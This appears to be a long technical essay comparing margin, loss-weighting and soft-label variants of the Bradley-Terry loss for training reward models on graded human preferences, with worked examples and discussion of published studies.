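The AI company INF used the scaled loss for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a reward model it released in 2024. Its training data came from Skywork's collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, which had no grades, so INF had GPT-4o judge whether each chosen answer was slightly better, better or much better than the rejected one. INF first multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the grade, then changed the multipliers to 1, 3 and 10. The model card reports that performance improved after the change but gives no figures. INF also used a new output layer and averaged two trained models, so the final model's scores can't show how much the multipliers contributed.

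The new weights can change which response the reward model scores higher. With three slight preferences for A and one strong preference for B, the gap moves from 0 to log(3/10), or −1.20, so B now scores higher. One "much better" label outweighs nine "slightly better" labels. The annotations don't determine whether the right ratio is 3 or 10. Afsharrad and colleagues raise this objection when they ask whether a strong preference should contribute twice or three times the gradient of a weak one.

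Steeper weights also concentrate the training signal in fewer pairs, which makes estimates less precise. A standard measure of this effect is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which estimates how many equally weighted examples would give an equally precise average. If the three grades were equally common, the effective sample size would be 86% of the actual number of pairs with weights of 1, 2 and 3, and 59% with weights of 1, 3 and 10. Under the second set, "much better" pairs would carry 71% of the total weight.

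The scaled loss puts all its weight on the chosen response, while cross-entropy against a graded target also needs some probability on the rejected one. For a pair with a single label, the scaled loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows, so no finite gap is best, whether the pair's weight is 1 or 10. The formula therefore doesn't support INF's explanation of why the loss works, which is that it is a form of cross-entropy in which the distribution of the model's reward gaps responds to the distribution of the grades.

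*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* borrows INF's weights but calls them margins. It applies them to pairs of responses rated good, normal or bad. The weight is 1 for pairs with the same rating, 3 for pairs one level apart, and 10 for a good response paired with a bad one. The resulting loss, listed as "w/ Margin", beats the plain loss by 0.7 and 1.6 points on a role-play test, but those gains are evidence about weights, not margins. A true margin of 10 would act like a weight of about 22,000 on well-fitted pairs, and at 80% agreement it would produce a reward gap of 11.1. Since papers use the letter m for both, the only safe way to tell them apart is by their position in the formula, where a margin is inside the logarithm and a weight is outside it.

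### Resistance to annotation errors

Wang and colleagues suggest that the scaled loss should also be less sensitive to annotation errors than the plain or margin loss. Annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close, so errors should be concentrated among slight preferences, which the scaled loss weights least.

Weighting the loss by preference strength lowers the share of the training signal that comes from wrong labels exactly when error rates and weights are negatively correlated. Suppose half the pairs are "slightly better" with 20% of labels wrong, and half are "much better" with 5% wrong. Under the plain loss, the share is 12.5%. With weights of 1 and 3, it falls to (0.20 + 3 × 0.05)/4, or 8.8%. If errors are equally common at every grade, as one might expect when annotators misclick or mix up the two responses, weighting leaves the share unchanged. If 5% of slight labels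 and 10% of strong labels are wrong, the same weights raise it from 7.5% to 8.8%.

Annotators' factual errors could well be concentrated among the strong grades. Under the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, annotators should choose "much better" if one answer is correct and the other isn't. An annotator who believes the dry-air explanation of stale bread and thinks the starch explanation is false should therefore call the worse answer much better. The scaled loss is particularly vulnerable to these errors. If the reward model ranks that pair correctly with a gap of 3, the wrong label produces a gradient of 2.86, as large as the combined gradients of 60 correctly ranked "slightly better" pairs at the same gap. With the margin loss, the gradient would be just under 1.

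Merging the annotations gives HelpSteer2-Preference some protection against wrong labels with high grades. With three annotators and a maximum spread of two points, a pair gets an overall grade of 3 only if at least two annotators chose 3 and the other chose at least 2. One confused annotator can't produce a wrong "much better", though a misconception shared by all three still can. Merging also weakens the case for the weights, because it has already removed pairs with a split vote on the winner, which probably included many of the errors on close pairs. INF's data has less protection because the grading rules on its model card give GPT-4o no way to mark the rejected answer as better, so a pair with a wrong label still gets a grade, possibly a high one.

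Wang and colleagues didn't test the claim directly, but they retrained their scaled model on noisier versions of the data and measured it on RewardBench. Putting back the 10% of tasks with widely spread annotations lowered the score by 1.0 point, and using every annotation instead of the three most similar lowered it by a further 0.4. Noise therefore still hurts a model trained with the weighted loss. Testing whether weighting reduces the harm would require the same experiment with the plain loss, which they don't report. The claim is plausible for data with several annotators per pair, but much less plausible for grades from a single judge.

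### Do the weights last through training?

More generally, weighting the loss may have little effect on a neural network. Loss weights affect which examples the model prioritizes when it can't fit them all, but a neural network can often fit every example in its training set.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, weighting the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but the effect had vanished after 1,000 passes through the data. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, about the same as the 78% for models that differed only in their random starting point. The result also held when they flipped 5% of the training labels, because the network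 could fit the wrong labels too.

The correspondence between weights and margins explains much of this. Suppose a network could adjust each pair's gap independently, starting from zero. Under the scaled loss, the gap Δ would grow at the rate w σ(−Δ), so after training time t it would satisfy Δ + e^Δ = 1 + wt. At t = 10, a pair with weight 1 has a gap of 2.18 and a pair with weight 3 has a gap of 3.32. At t = 1,000, the gaps are 6.90 and 8.00. The difference stays close to log 3 while both gaps keep growing, so the weight's proportional effect on the gap shrinks.

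Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a corresponding result for linear models. If the model can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent with any bounded set of weights approaches the same decision boundary, the one that keeps the closest examples as far away as possible. The weights affect only how fast it gets there. If the model can't separate the data, the weights do affect the final solution, as they do in the weighted vote.

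This theory has little bearing on the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments. Wang and colleagues trained their Bradley-Terry models for only one epoch, about 53 updates (6,766 pairs in batches of 128), because longer training led to overfitting. Each pair is used once, before the model has fitted it, so its weight has full effect. In their closest experiment, Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. Their weights also favoured one class over the other, whereas weighting by grade favours some comparisons over others, regardless of which response won.

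The theory suggests that weights of 1, 2 and 3 have no fixed meaning, since their effect depends on how long and how closely a model fits its data. It also limits how far we can treat weights as repeated sampling, because a weight of 3 can stand in for two extra copies of a pair but not for two new pairs with the same grade. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples of one class changed the network's predictions even after long training, while reducing that class's weight did not.

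Xu and colleagues also found that training on separable data can go faster if the examples closest to the boundary get the largest weights. The scaled loss instead gives the largest weights to the clearest preferences. Which weighting is better depends on label quality. If labels on close pairs are reliable, those pairs are the most informative about fine distinctions, and giving them a third of the weight is wasteful. Wang and colleagues argue only that errors are more common on close pairs than on clear ones. Reducing the weight of close pairs makes sense if those errors are frequent enough to outweigh the benefit of the correct labels.

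A margin wouldn't solve the problem for a developer who trained for many epochs. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues, 2021) showed for linear classifiers that adding a constant inside the loss also becomes ineffective once training continues past zero error. Multiplying the model's output inside the loss does have a lasting effect. For a reward model, this would mean dividing the gap by a number that grows with the grade. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) instead changes the shape of the loss so that, for large gaps, it falls as a power of the gap, Δ^(−α), rather than exponentially. A weight w then has the same effect as dividing the gap by w^(1/α), however large the gap becomes.

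## How do soft labels encode preference strength?

The soft-label loss turns the grade into a probability and trains the reward model to predict that probability. If an annotator marks the freezer answer about stale bread as "significantly better", the developer might record a 95% chance that it is the better answer instead of a certain win. With p(k) as the probability assigned to grade k, the loss is

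L(Δ) = −p(k) log σ(Δ) − (1 − p(k)) log σ(−Δ)

The plain loss is the special case p(k) = 1.

### A finite target for every pair

The formula is the same as the average plain loss over a group of votes in which a share p favours the chosen response. A soft label of 0.95 therefore treats one graded judgment like a poll with 95 votes for the chosen response and 5 against. The derivative is again σ(Δ) − p(k), which is zero at

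Δ = log( p(k) / (1 − p(k)) )

The table uses Apple's four labels. The last column shows how much reinforcement learning would multiply the odds of the better response at each row's gap, with the penalty strength β set to 1.

| Grade | Soft label p(k) | Target gap | Lowest possible loss | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.20 | 19 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.42 | 5.7 |
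| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.56 | 3 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 1.9 |

Soft labels are the only one of the three modifications that gives a single labelled pair a finite target for the reward gap. Once the gap passes the target, the loss's derivative with respect to the gap becomes positive, so training shrinks the gap. Under the margin and scaled losses, the gap keeps growing unless other labels counteract it.

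Because log σ(−Δ) equals log σ(Δ) − Δ, the loss can also be written as

L(Δ) = −log σ(Δ) + (1 − p(k)) Δ

This is the plain loss plus a penalty proportional to the reward gap. The penalty per unit of gap is 0.05 for "significantly better" and 0.35 for "negligibly better", so the loss penalizes the same gap seven times as heavily on the weakest pairs.

When annotators disagree, the fitted gap is the log-odds of the average target. Suppose a share s of annotators prefers A and everyone gives the same grade, which assigns probability p to the response they prefer. The average target for A is then s p + (1 − s)(1 − p). With s = 0.8 and p = 0.95, it is 0.77, which gives a gap of 1.21, compared with 1.39 under the plain loss. The gap is smaller because the soft labels add uncertainty to the disagreement between annotators.

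With many votes per pair, soft labels still rank the two familiar examples in the reverse order of their grades. The gap is 1.07 for the answers that differ by a spelling mistake (99% agreement, "slightly better") and 0.36 for the warm and blunt answers (60% agreement, strongest grade). With one label per pair, the targets are 1.10 and 2.94, which match the order of the grades.

Soft labels also move the reward model towards a minority with strong preferences. If 80% slightly prefer A and 20% strongly prefer B, the average target is 0.61 and the reward gap is 0.45 in favour of A, compared with 0.29 with weights and 2.11 with margins. Each vote moves the average target away from one half in proportion to p − 0.5, which is 0.45, 0.35, 0.25 or 0.15, from the strongest preference to the weakest. Apple's labels therefore have the same effect on which response scores higher as weighting votes in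 the ratio 9:7:5:3. A strong vote counts 1.8 times as much as a slight one, compared with three times as much under the weights in HelpSteer2-Preference.

### Apple's reward model

Gunter, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced this loss in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* for the models behind Apple's writing and summarising features. Apple chose the four probabilities in the table, although Afsharrad and colleagues quote them only as an example of "an arbitrary probability assignment". Apple treats them as hyperparameters and requires only that a stronger grade get a higher probability.

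The labels are evenly spaced in probability, but the reward gaps they target are not. The target gap rises by 0.48 from the weakest grade to the next, then by 0.64, then by 1.21. The top grade's target gap is also the most sensitive to the developer's choice of label. Raising the top label from 0.95 to 0.97 increases its target gap from 2.94 to 3.48, while raising the bottom label from 0.65 to 0.67 increases its target gap by only 0.09.

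Apple's annotators also graded each response by itself. For instruction following, truthfulness and harmlessness, they marked a major issue, a minor issue or no issue. For verbosity, they marked the response as too verbose, too short or just right. Apple added four small classifiers to the reward model to predict these grades from the same internal representation that produces the reward. The full training loss is

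L = L(soft label) + λ L(single-response grades)

The second term sums eight cross-entropies, one for each of the four properties of each of the two responses, and λ sets its weight. For the bread pair, the comparison label shows that the freezer answer was preferred, and the truthfulness grade can also show that the dry-air answer contains an error. These grades affect the reward only through the shared representation. Apple therefore doesn't need to convert rating points into log-odds, whereas UltraRM did so through its margins.

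Apple reports that the soft-label loss worked better than Llama 2's margin loss and that the single-response grades improved the reward model's accuracy. It gives no figures for either claim and doesn't state which margins it tried. This is weak evidence, especially since margin size matters so much.

Apple's next report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), describes a similar recipe with "a preference loss function along with single-sided grading as regularization" and doesn't mention soft labels. Apple may well have kept them, since the report refers back to the 2024 version, but the description would also fit the plain loss.

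According to the 2025 report, human graders' preferences differed on about 20–30% of a random sample of the data, usually for prompts that were subjective, difficult or obscure. If this means that two graders picked opposite winners, and if all pairs were equally hard, a 25% rate would imply that about 85% of graders prefer the same response in each pair, because 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 is 0.255. That is in the middle of Apple's range of labels, so the labels' general level is plausible. Confirming the four separate values would require the rate of disagreement at each grade.

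### Where the probabilities come from

Apple uses a fixed table to convert one person's grade into a label. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) applies soft labels to tuning language models directly. It instead defines a soft label as an estimate of the true probability that one response beats the other, and describes estimating this probability from the votes of several raters or from a model's scores.

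Vote shares require several annotators per pair, but the annotators don't need to grade their preferences. The shares add nothing if the developer has kept every vote, because averaging the plain loss over those votes gives the same formula. Small panels give unreliable shares. If 80% of people would prefer A, a panel of five is unanimous for A about a third of the time. The soft label is then 1, and the pair has no finite target for the reward difference.

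When an existing reward model supplies the probabilities, the new model learns to copy it, including its errors. This technique is called knowledge distillation. If the existing model has a reward gap of 2 on a pair, the label is σ(2), or about 0.88, and the new model's target gap is also 2.

Uniform label smoothing keeps reward gaps from growing without limit, but it gives a "slightly better" pair the same target probability as a "significantly better" one. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) uses it as a baseline with a smoothing parameter of 0.1. In the usual form, this makes every label 0.9 and every target gap 2.20.

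Results conflict on whether label smoothing helps. *GRAM* (2025) rewrites the smoothed loss as the plain loss plus ε times the gap, which is the same form as above with a constant coefficient, and describes smoothing as critical for its reward models. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) found that neither smoothing nor a margin consistently improved results, whether on data like the training set or on new kinds of data. The conflict may arise because GRAM's reward model generates a label identifying the better response, while the baselines in the other paper score each response with a classifier.

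Since smoothing may help even without grades, a fair test of Apple's labels would compare them with a constant label of about the same average size. Apple doesn't report such a test, and Llama 2's ablation lacks the equivalent control, a constant margin.

### Grades as guesses about the population

Afsharrad and colleagues object that no model of human grading supports soft labels. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, supply part of one. They treat each annotator as a random draw from the population and turn each grade into a number Z between 0 and 1. Their only assumption is that Z is right on average:

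E[Z | prompt, response 1, response 2] = P(response 1 beats response 2)

The probability on the right is the share of the whole population that prefers response 1. The paper calls the assumption "wisdom of the crowd", after Francis Galton's 1907 report on a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198.

Suppose 80% of people prefer A and annotators can choose only B, a tie or A, coded as 0, 0.5 and 1. The assumption holds if 40% of annotators choose a tie and 60% choose A, because the average label is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. It also holds for ordinary votes if 80% choose A. Liu and colleagues would change the instructions to give finer grades a numerical meaning. For example, "slightly better" would mean that 75% of the population prefers that response.

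Under this assumption, grades don't change what the reward model ultimately learns. The loss is linear in Z, so the expected loss depends only on the average of Z, which is the same with or without grades. The best gap is therefore still the log-odds of the population share. Because 99% of people prefer the clean answer in the spelling pair, its gap would be 4.60 as before, and annotators would have to give it nearly the highest grade. Apple's scale can't satisfy the assumption for this pair, since labels of at most 0.95 can't average 0.99.

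Graded labels can reduce noise. Given a label of 0.75, a developer could produce a binary label by tossing a coin that lands on A 75% of the time. The average is the same, but the coin adds randomness. Liu and colleagues use this relation to compare Rademacher complexities, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random noise. A lower value gives a tighter bound on the difference between a model's loss on the training data and its loss on new data. They prove that the complexity with graded labels is never higher than with binary labels or lower than with the exact population shares. The theorem doesn't quantify the improvement.

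The assumption could require annotators to be very precise. When 80% of people prefer A, a single vote has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If annotators on Apple's scale chose only the two nearest labels, 0.75 and 0.85, equally often, the variance would be 0.0025, so one label would be as precise as the average of 64 votes. Annotators would have to know the population's opinion to within five percentage points, which seems unlikely. The assumption also allows much noisier grades, but then the benefit is smaller.

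Liu and colleagues tested the theory with simulated grades. They treated the probabilities from a strong reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, as the true ones and generated labels that satisfied the assumption. A one-billion-parameter Llama model reached 76.7% accuracy on RewardBench with binary labels, 80.2% with three levels, 81.0% with five levels and 81.9% with the exact probabilities. A two-billion-parameter Gemma model improved from 82.4% with binary labels to 85.8% with five levels. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the gains were less than half a percentage point.

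These averages over five training runs show that less noisy labels help, particularly on unfamiliar data. The simulation guaranteed the lower noise, so the results are not evidence that human grades are less noisy in this way.

### An ensemble's estimate of preference strength

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* measures preference strength with ten reward models, trained on the same comparisons from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset in different random orders. A pair's strength is the reward of the response the annotator chose minus the reward of the one they rejected, averaged over the ten models. This average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, which means the rejected response got the higher reward on average, even though the models had been trained on the opposite label.

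The estimate reflects label quality as well as preference strength. In the validation set, GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest estimated strength, 54.4% of pairs with a strength near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest. If GPT-4 is a fair judge, a strongly negative value therefore usually indicates a wrong label.

The paper's "soft labels" use the same smoothing value for every pair that is smoothed, so only the margin depends on the estimated preference strength. The printed formula puts the margin outside the logarithm, where it would not affect the gradient, but the description matches Llama 2's margin loss.

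Label smoothing helped on the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences. With the plain loss, the training loss on these pairs quickly approached zero while the validation loss rose, which the paper attributes to the model learning superficial patterns. Smoothing kept the training loss from reaching zero and improved accuracy. Combining smoothing with a margin worked particularly well, although the margin had added little by itself.

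A margin helped slightly on ambiguous pairs, but smoothing had almost no effect. If labels split evenly between similar responses, s is 0.5 and the formula gives an average target of 0.5 for any p, so the best gap is zero with or without smoothing. On strong pairs the labels agree, and smoothing makes the best gap finite instead of infinite.

The combined loss also has a simple target. If a margin m shifts the gap in both terms, the minimum moves to

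Δ = m + log( p / (1 − p) )

In one pair from the paper, one response refuses to give a singer's home address and the other provides one. The ensemble's average gap for this pair was 9.16. If that value were the margin and the label were 0.9, the target gap would be 11.36. Smoothing makes the target finite, but the margin makes it very large.

For the full dataset, "Soft Label + Margin" smooths only pairs with negative strength and gives every pair a margin. The paper then used several reward models to train a language model with PPO, without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. With the plain loss or a margin alone, the language model's distance from the original rose sharply and erratically late in training. It rose steadily with "Soft Label + Margin" and with two methods that flipped suspect labels instead of smoothing them. The stability therefore seems to come from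 dealing with wrong labels, not from soft labels in particular.

### From gradients to the spread of rewards

The table compares gradient sizes for a pair with the strongest grade. All the gradients widen the gap except those marked "reversed", which shrink it.

| Loss | Δ = −3 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 3 | Δ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Margin of 3 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
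| Weight of 3 | 2.86 | 1.50 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Soft label of 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.003, reversed | 0.05, reversed |

These patterns affect reinforcement learning by changing the size of the reward gaps. Apple's algorithm samples several responses to a prompt and calculates each one's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the others from its own reward. If two responses have a reward gap of 3, the higher-reward response gets an advantage of 3 and the other gets −3, ignoring the penalty for moving away from the original model. Doubling the gap doubles both advantages but leaves the strength of the penalty unchanged, so the language model moves further from its starting point.

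The spread of scores under the plain loss depends on how much the labels disagree and how long training lasts, so a "negligibly better" pair whose labels all agree can end up with as wide a gap as any other. A margin widens the spread most on the pairs with the highest grades, which is consistent with the split between high and low scores in Llama 2's reward model. A loss weight of 3 widens it much less, because it adds less than 0.1 to the plain gradient when the gap is 3.

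The soft label behaves almost like the plain loss on misranked pairs, but it holds the reward gap near 2.94. At a gap of 6, its gradient is as large as the margin loss's but has the opposite sign. This limit applies only to pairs that are compared directly, so the full range of rewards can be wider. If A beats B and B beats C, each by 2.94, then A and C are 5.88 apart unless the data also includes a direct comparison of the two.

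Liu and colleagues' experiment with ties shows that finite targets can greatly change the size of reward gaps with little effect on accuracy. A tie is a soft label of 0.5, with a target gap of zero. They trained on 32,768 pairs and measured cross-entropy against the probabilities from the Skywork model. With no ties, the Gemma model scored 6.48, far worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving every response the same reward. Since the model ranked 94% of held-out pairs correctly, only very large and overconfident gaps could produce such a loss. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, the loss fell to 0.60, while accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.2% to 84.9%. For the Llama model, the loss fell from 1.04 to 0.33 and accuracy barely changed.

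A fixed target can also be too small at the top of the scale. An answer with a dangerous medical error and one that is merely unhelpful may both lose to a good answer by "significantly better", which gives both comparisons a target gap of 2.94. If the model learns a larger gap for the dangerous answer from other pairs, training on this label shrinks it. Lowering β doesn't solve this, because it also increases every other target gap, including the 0.62 for pairs that annotators could hardly tell apart.

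## What would annotators have to be doing for each loss to be right?

The plain Bradley-Terry loss is based on a model in which an annotator forms a noisy impression of each response and picks the one that seems better. Afsharrad and colleagues object that the margin, scaled and soft-label losses have no such model, and that it is "unclear what assumptions about human preference behavior would lead to" these formulas. One way to test this objection is to look for annotator behaviour that would make each formula correct.

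### A margin as a threshold for noticing

Suppose an annotator reports a preference only when one response seems better than the other by more than m. If the noise in each impression follows a Gumbel distribution, the noise in the difference is logistic. The probability that the annotator reports preferring A is then σ(Δ − m), and the margin loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) uses this derivation to add a margin to direct preference optimization.

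When m is the same for every pair, the formula is part of a model that the statisticians Rao and Kupper published in 1967 for comparisons with ties. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, relate their own margin to it. The full model has three outcomes:

- P(A better) = σ(Δ − m)
- P(B better) = σ(−Δ − m)
- P(tie) = 1 − σ(Δ − m) − σ(−Δ − m)

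If two responses are equally good and m = 1, each has a 0.27 probability of being preferred, and the remaining 0.46 is the probability of a tie. With m = 3, the two preference probabilities sum to 0.09. Rao and Kupper's likelihood includes ties, and each tie pulls the gap towards zero. The margin loss has no term for ties, so it leaves the remaining probability unexplained.

The missing term matters even if annotators follow the tie model exactly. Say the true gap is 1 and the threshold is 1. Annotators then pick A 50% of the time, pick B 12% of the time and call a tie 38% of the time. If the developer discards the ties, A has 81% of the remaining votes. The plain loss fits a gap of 1.43 to those votes, and the margin loss fits 2.21. Dropping the ties has made the votes more one-sided than the true gap warrants, so the right correction would shrink the gap, but the margin widens it. The correct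 log-odds for a vote that survives are

log( (1 + e^(m + Δ)) / (1 + e^(m − Δ)) )

and a developer who knew m could use this expression to recover the true gap of 1.

Margins that depend on the grade have the opposite problem. With Llama 2's larger set (0, 1, 2 and 3) and two equally good responses, the probabilities of the four grades sum to 0.94 in each direction, or 1.87 in total, when they should sum to 1. A noisy gap above 3 is also above 2, 1 and 0, so the formula counts one judgment under several grades. Giving "better" its own probability would require subtracting the next grade's, which yields σ(Δ − 2) − σ(Δ − 3), as in the ordered logit. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their objectives "margin-exceedance surrogates, not normalized ordinal likelihoods". Afsharrad and colleagues are therefore right that the margin loss isn't a model of graded labels, although it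 is recognisably part of one.

An annotator's threshold might be a fixed difference in quality, in which case they are grading the size of the gap, or a difference that stands out from their own uncertainty, in which case they are grading something closer to confidence. If q is the amount of noise in judgments about a given prompt, Khorasani and colleagues show that the first annotator reports A with probability σ((Δ − m)/q) and the second with probability σ(Δ/q − m). With a gap Δ of 2 and a threshold m of 1, both formulas give 0.73 on a clear prompt with q = 1. On a vague prompt with q = 2, the first gives 0.62 and the second gives 0.50.

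These annotators can't be distinguished by their votes alone, because doubling both the gap and the noise leaves every win probability unchanged. Khorasani and colleagues prove that known margins can separate the two under the fixed-quality threshold, but only when a prompt has several comparisons whose margins don't behave like differences between fixed scores. Margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 3 for A over C would qualify, because fixed scores would make the last margin 2. But most prompts in their training data have only one distinct pair of responses.

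### What a weight could stand for

The most literal reading of the scaled loss treats a grade as a number of votes. If three independent annotators compare the responses, the probability that all three pick A is σ(Δ)³, and its negative logarithm is the plain loss multiplied by 3. On this reading, giving "much better" a weight of 3 is right only if the grade means that three independent annotators all picked A.

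One person's three votes aren't independent, though. An annotator who wrongly believes that dry air makes bread go stale casts all three for the same mistake. The reading also leaves out split panels. When the responses are equally good, a panel of three is unanimous only 25% of the time. Given that it is unanimous, the odds that it chose A are e^(3Δ), which is a probability of σ(3Δ). If 80% of the "much better" votes on a pair favour A, the fitted gap under that formula is 0.46, compared with 1.39 if everyone had said "slightly better" with the same split. A consistent version of the panel model would therefore give the strongly graded pair a smaller gap, the opposite of what the developer wanted.

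A second candidate is that the grade measures how reliable the label is. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) describes the standard noise model, in which a random process flips each true preference with a probability ε below one half. The chance of seeing A chosen is then

(1 − ε) σ(Δ) + ε σ(−Δ)

At a gap of zero, this likelihood gives the plain gradient multiplied by 1 − 2ε. Reliability therefore acts like a weight near zero, where weights of 3 and 1 would match error rates of, for example, 5% and 35%, but not at larger gaps. When the model scores the rejected response 3 higher than the chosen one, an error rate of 5% gives a gradient of only 0.44, because the label is now more likely to be wrong. The plain loss gives 0.95, and a weight of 3 gives 2.86. A weight based on reliability therefore gives the largest gradients where the label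 is most likely to be wrong.

The grade could instead measure how bad it is to get a pair wrong. Ranking a dangerous dose above a safe one is worse than ranking a clumsy sentence above a neat one, and a developer may reasonably want to prioritize the first pair in training. This reading is the most defensible because it doesn't assume that annotators produce grades by any particular process. Their votes follow Bradley-Terry, and the developer decides which errors matter.

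Reading the scaled loss as cost-sensitive requires each pair to have a single weight, whichever response an annotator prefers. If everyone who compares the two doses says "much better", whichever side they take, the weight cancels and the fitted gap is the ordinary log-odds. In practice each annotator gives a grade along with a vote, so the two sides can give different grades, and the weights then change the fitted gap. In that case the scaled loss adds up votes by intensity instead of giving a cost-sensitive estimate of what people choose. That may be a good rule, but the developer should choose it deliberately.

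### Soft labels need forecasters

Of the three losses, the soft-label loss rests on the clearest assumption about annotators. Apple's 2024 report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, treats σ(Δ) as the probability that an annotator prefers one response, and sets a target for that probability at each grade. A target of 0.95 for "significantly better" means that 19 out of 20 annotators would pick the same response. A developer with a second annotator's label for each pair could check this directly.

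Soft labels could pass the check and still make the fitted gap too small. Suppose 85% of people prefer A. If annotators vote for their own favourite, two of them agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15², or about 0.745. If each annotator attaches that number to their vote as the soft label, the labels are perfectly calibrated, in the sense that a second annotator agrees as often as reported. But the average target for A is 0.85 × 0.745 + 0.15 × 0.255, or about 0.67, so the fitted gap is 0.71, while the log-odds of the population share are 1.73.

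The gap is correct if the annotators instead predict what share of people prefer each response. Everyone, including those who prefer B, would then mark A as the response most people prefer and report 85%. These labels satisfy Liu and colleagues' wisdom-of-the-crowd assumption, which requires labels to average to the population share. The honest voters' labels average 0.745, so they violate it. But an ordinary preference task asks annotators which response they think is better, not how many people would prefer it.

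A soft label of 0.9 can also be read as a 90% chance that the recorded winner is the true one. Under that reading, soft labels count the noise twice when there are many votes per pair. Suppose 99% of people truly prefer A and 10% of labels are flipped at random. A then wins 89% of the recorded votes, and the plain loss fits a gap of 2.11. Soft labels of 0.9 lower the fitted gap to 1.47, further from the true 4.60.

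Soft labels may help in practice because they limit the damage when a network memorises a wrong label, which can happen even if it sees each pair only once or twice. They can do this whether or not their probabilities are accurate. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* divided its validation set into 20 bands of estimated preference strength. The differences between training methods came mainly from the bands with ambiguous or probably wrong labels.

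### Size, confidence and expected agreement

Under these reconstructions, the grade has to measure something different for each loss. It should measure the size of the quality difference for the margin, the annotator's confidence in having picked the right side for the reliability reading of the weights, and the share of other people who would agree for the soft label. The three often rise together, so one scale can seem to serve for all of them, but it is easy to find pairs on which one is high and another is low.

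| Pair | Size of the difference | Annotator's confidence | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer with and without a spelling mistake | Small | High | High |
| A warm and a blunt answer to a personal question | Large, in the eyes of each side | High | Low |
| Two drug doses, one dangerous, judged by someone who can't tell which | Large | Low | Low |

Llama 2's lowest grade, "negligibly better / unsure", combines two of the columns in one option. An annotator who finds two answers almost identical would choose it, and so would one who can't work out which answer's dose is dangerous. Both pairs would get a margin of zero, even though the difference between the second pair's answers is large.

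Pairs like the warm and blunt answers are common in real data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets with several annotators per pair. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs and could call a tie or mark one response as "slightly" or "significantly" better. In 11% of pairs, annotators significantly preferred opposite responses. The figure for HelpSteer2 was 15%, but its preference strengths came from separate helpfulness scores, where a difference of two or more points counted as significant.

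In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. About 28% of these pairs in MultiPref, and more than 60% in HelpSteer2, had strong preferences on both sides. In one example, a user asks how to design a video game whose objective is to overthrow the US government. One response refuses and the other enthusiastically helps. An annotator who thinks the refusal is absurd and one who thinks the compliance is reckless could both reasonably rate their choice as significantly better.

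On a pair like that, a grade of "significantly better" is accurate as a report of size or confidence but very wrong as a forecast of agreement. Apple's label would imply 95% agreement whichever response the annotator preferred. The reliability reading does little better, because a dissenting vote need not be a mistake. When Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement in samples of the contested pairs, they found verbosity in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, underspecified prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in only 14% and 24%. These percentages are rough, because the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, with kappas just below 0.6, and a case could have several. Still, most of the disagreement seems to come from differences in what people want from an answer, which a random flip models poorly.

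Zhang and colleagues also built a reward model that separates the size of a preference from disagreement about it. The model predicts a mean and a variance for each response's reward, so the difference between two rewards has a normal distribution. Fixed boundaries, set by hand, divide that difference into labels. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. This is a complete probability model of graded labels, and it appeared before Afsharrad and colleagues presented theirs as the first principled framework for such data.

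On MultiPref, the new model ranked pairs about as well as a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels (66.4% against 66.3%). It was better at identifying pairs where annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions, scoring 0.615 where chance is 0.5. The size of the Bradley-Terry model's reward gap scored 0.458 on the same task. Both scores are weak, but the below-chance result means that a small reward gap does not indicate disagreement among annotators, at least in models trained the usual way.

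### What the instructions ask for

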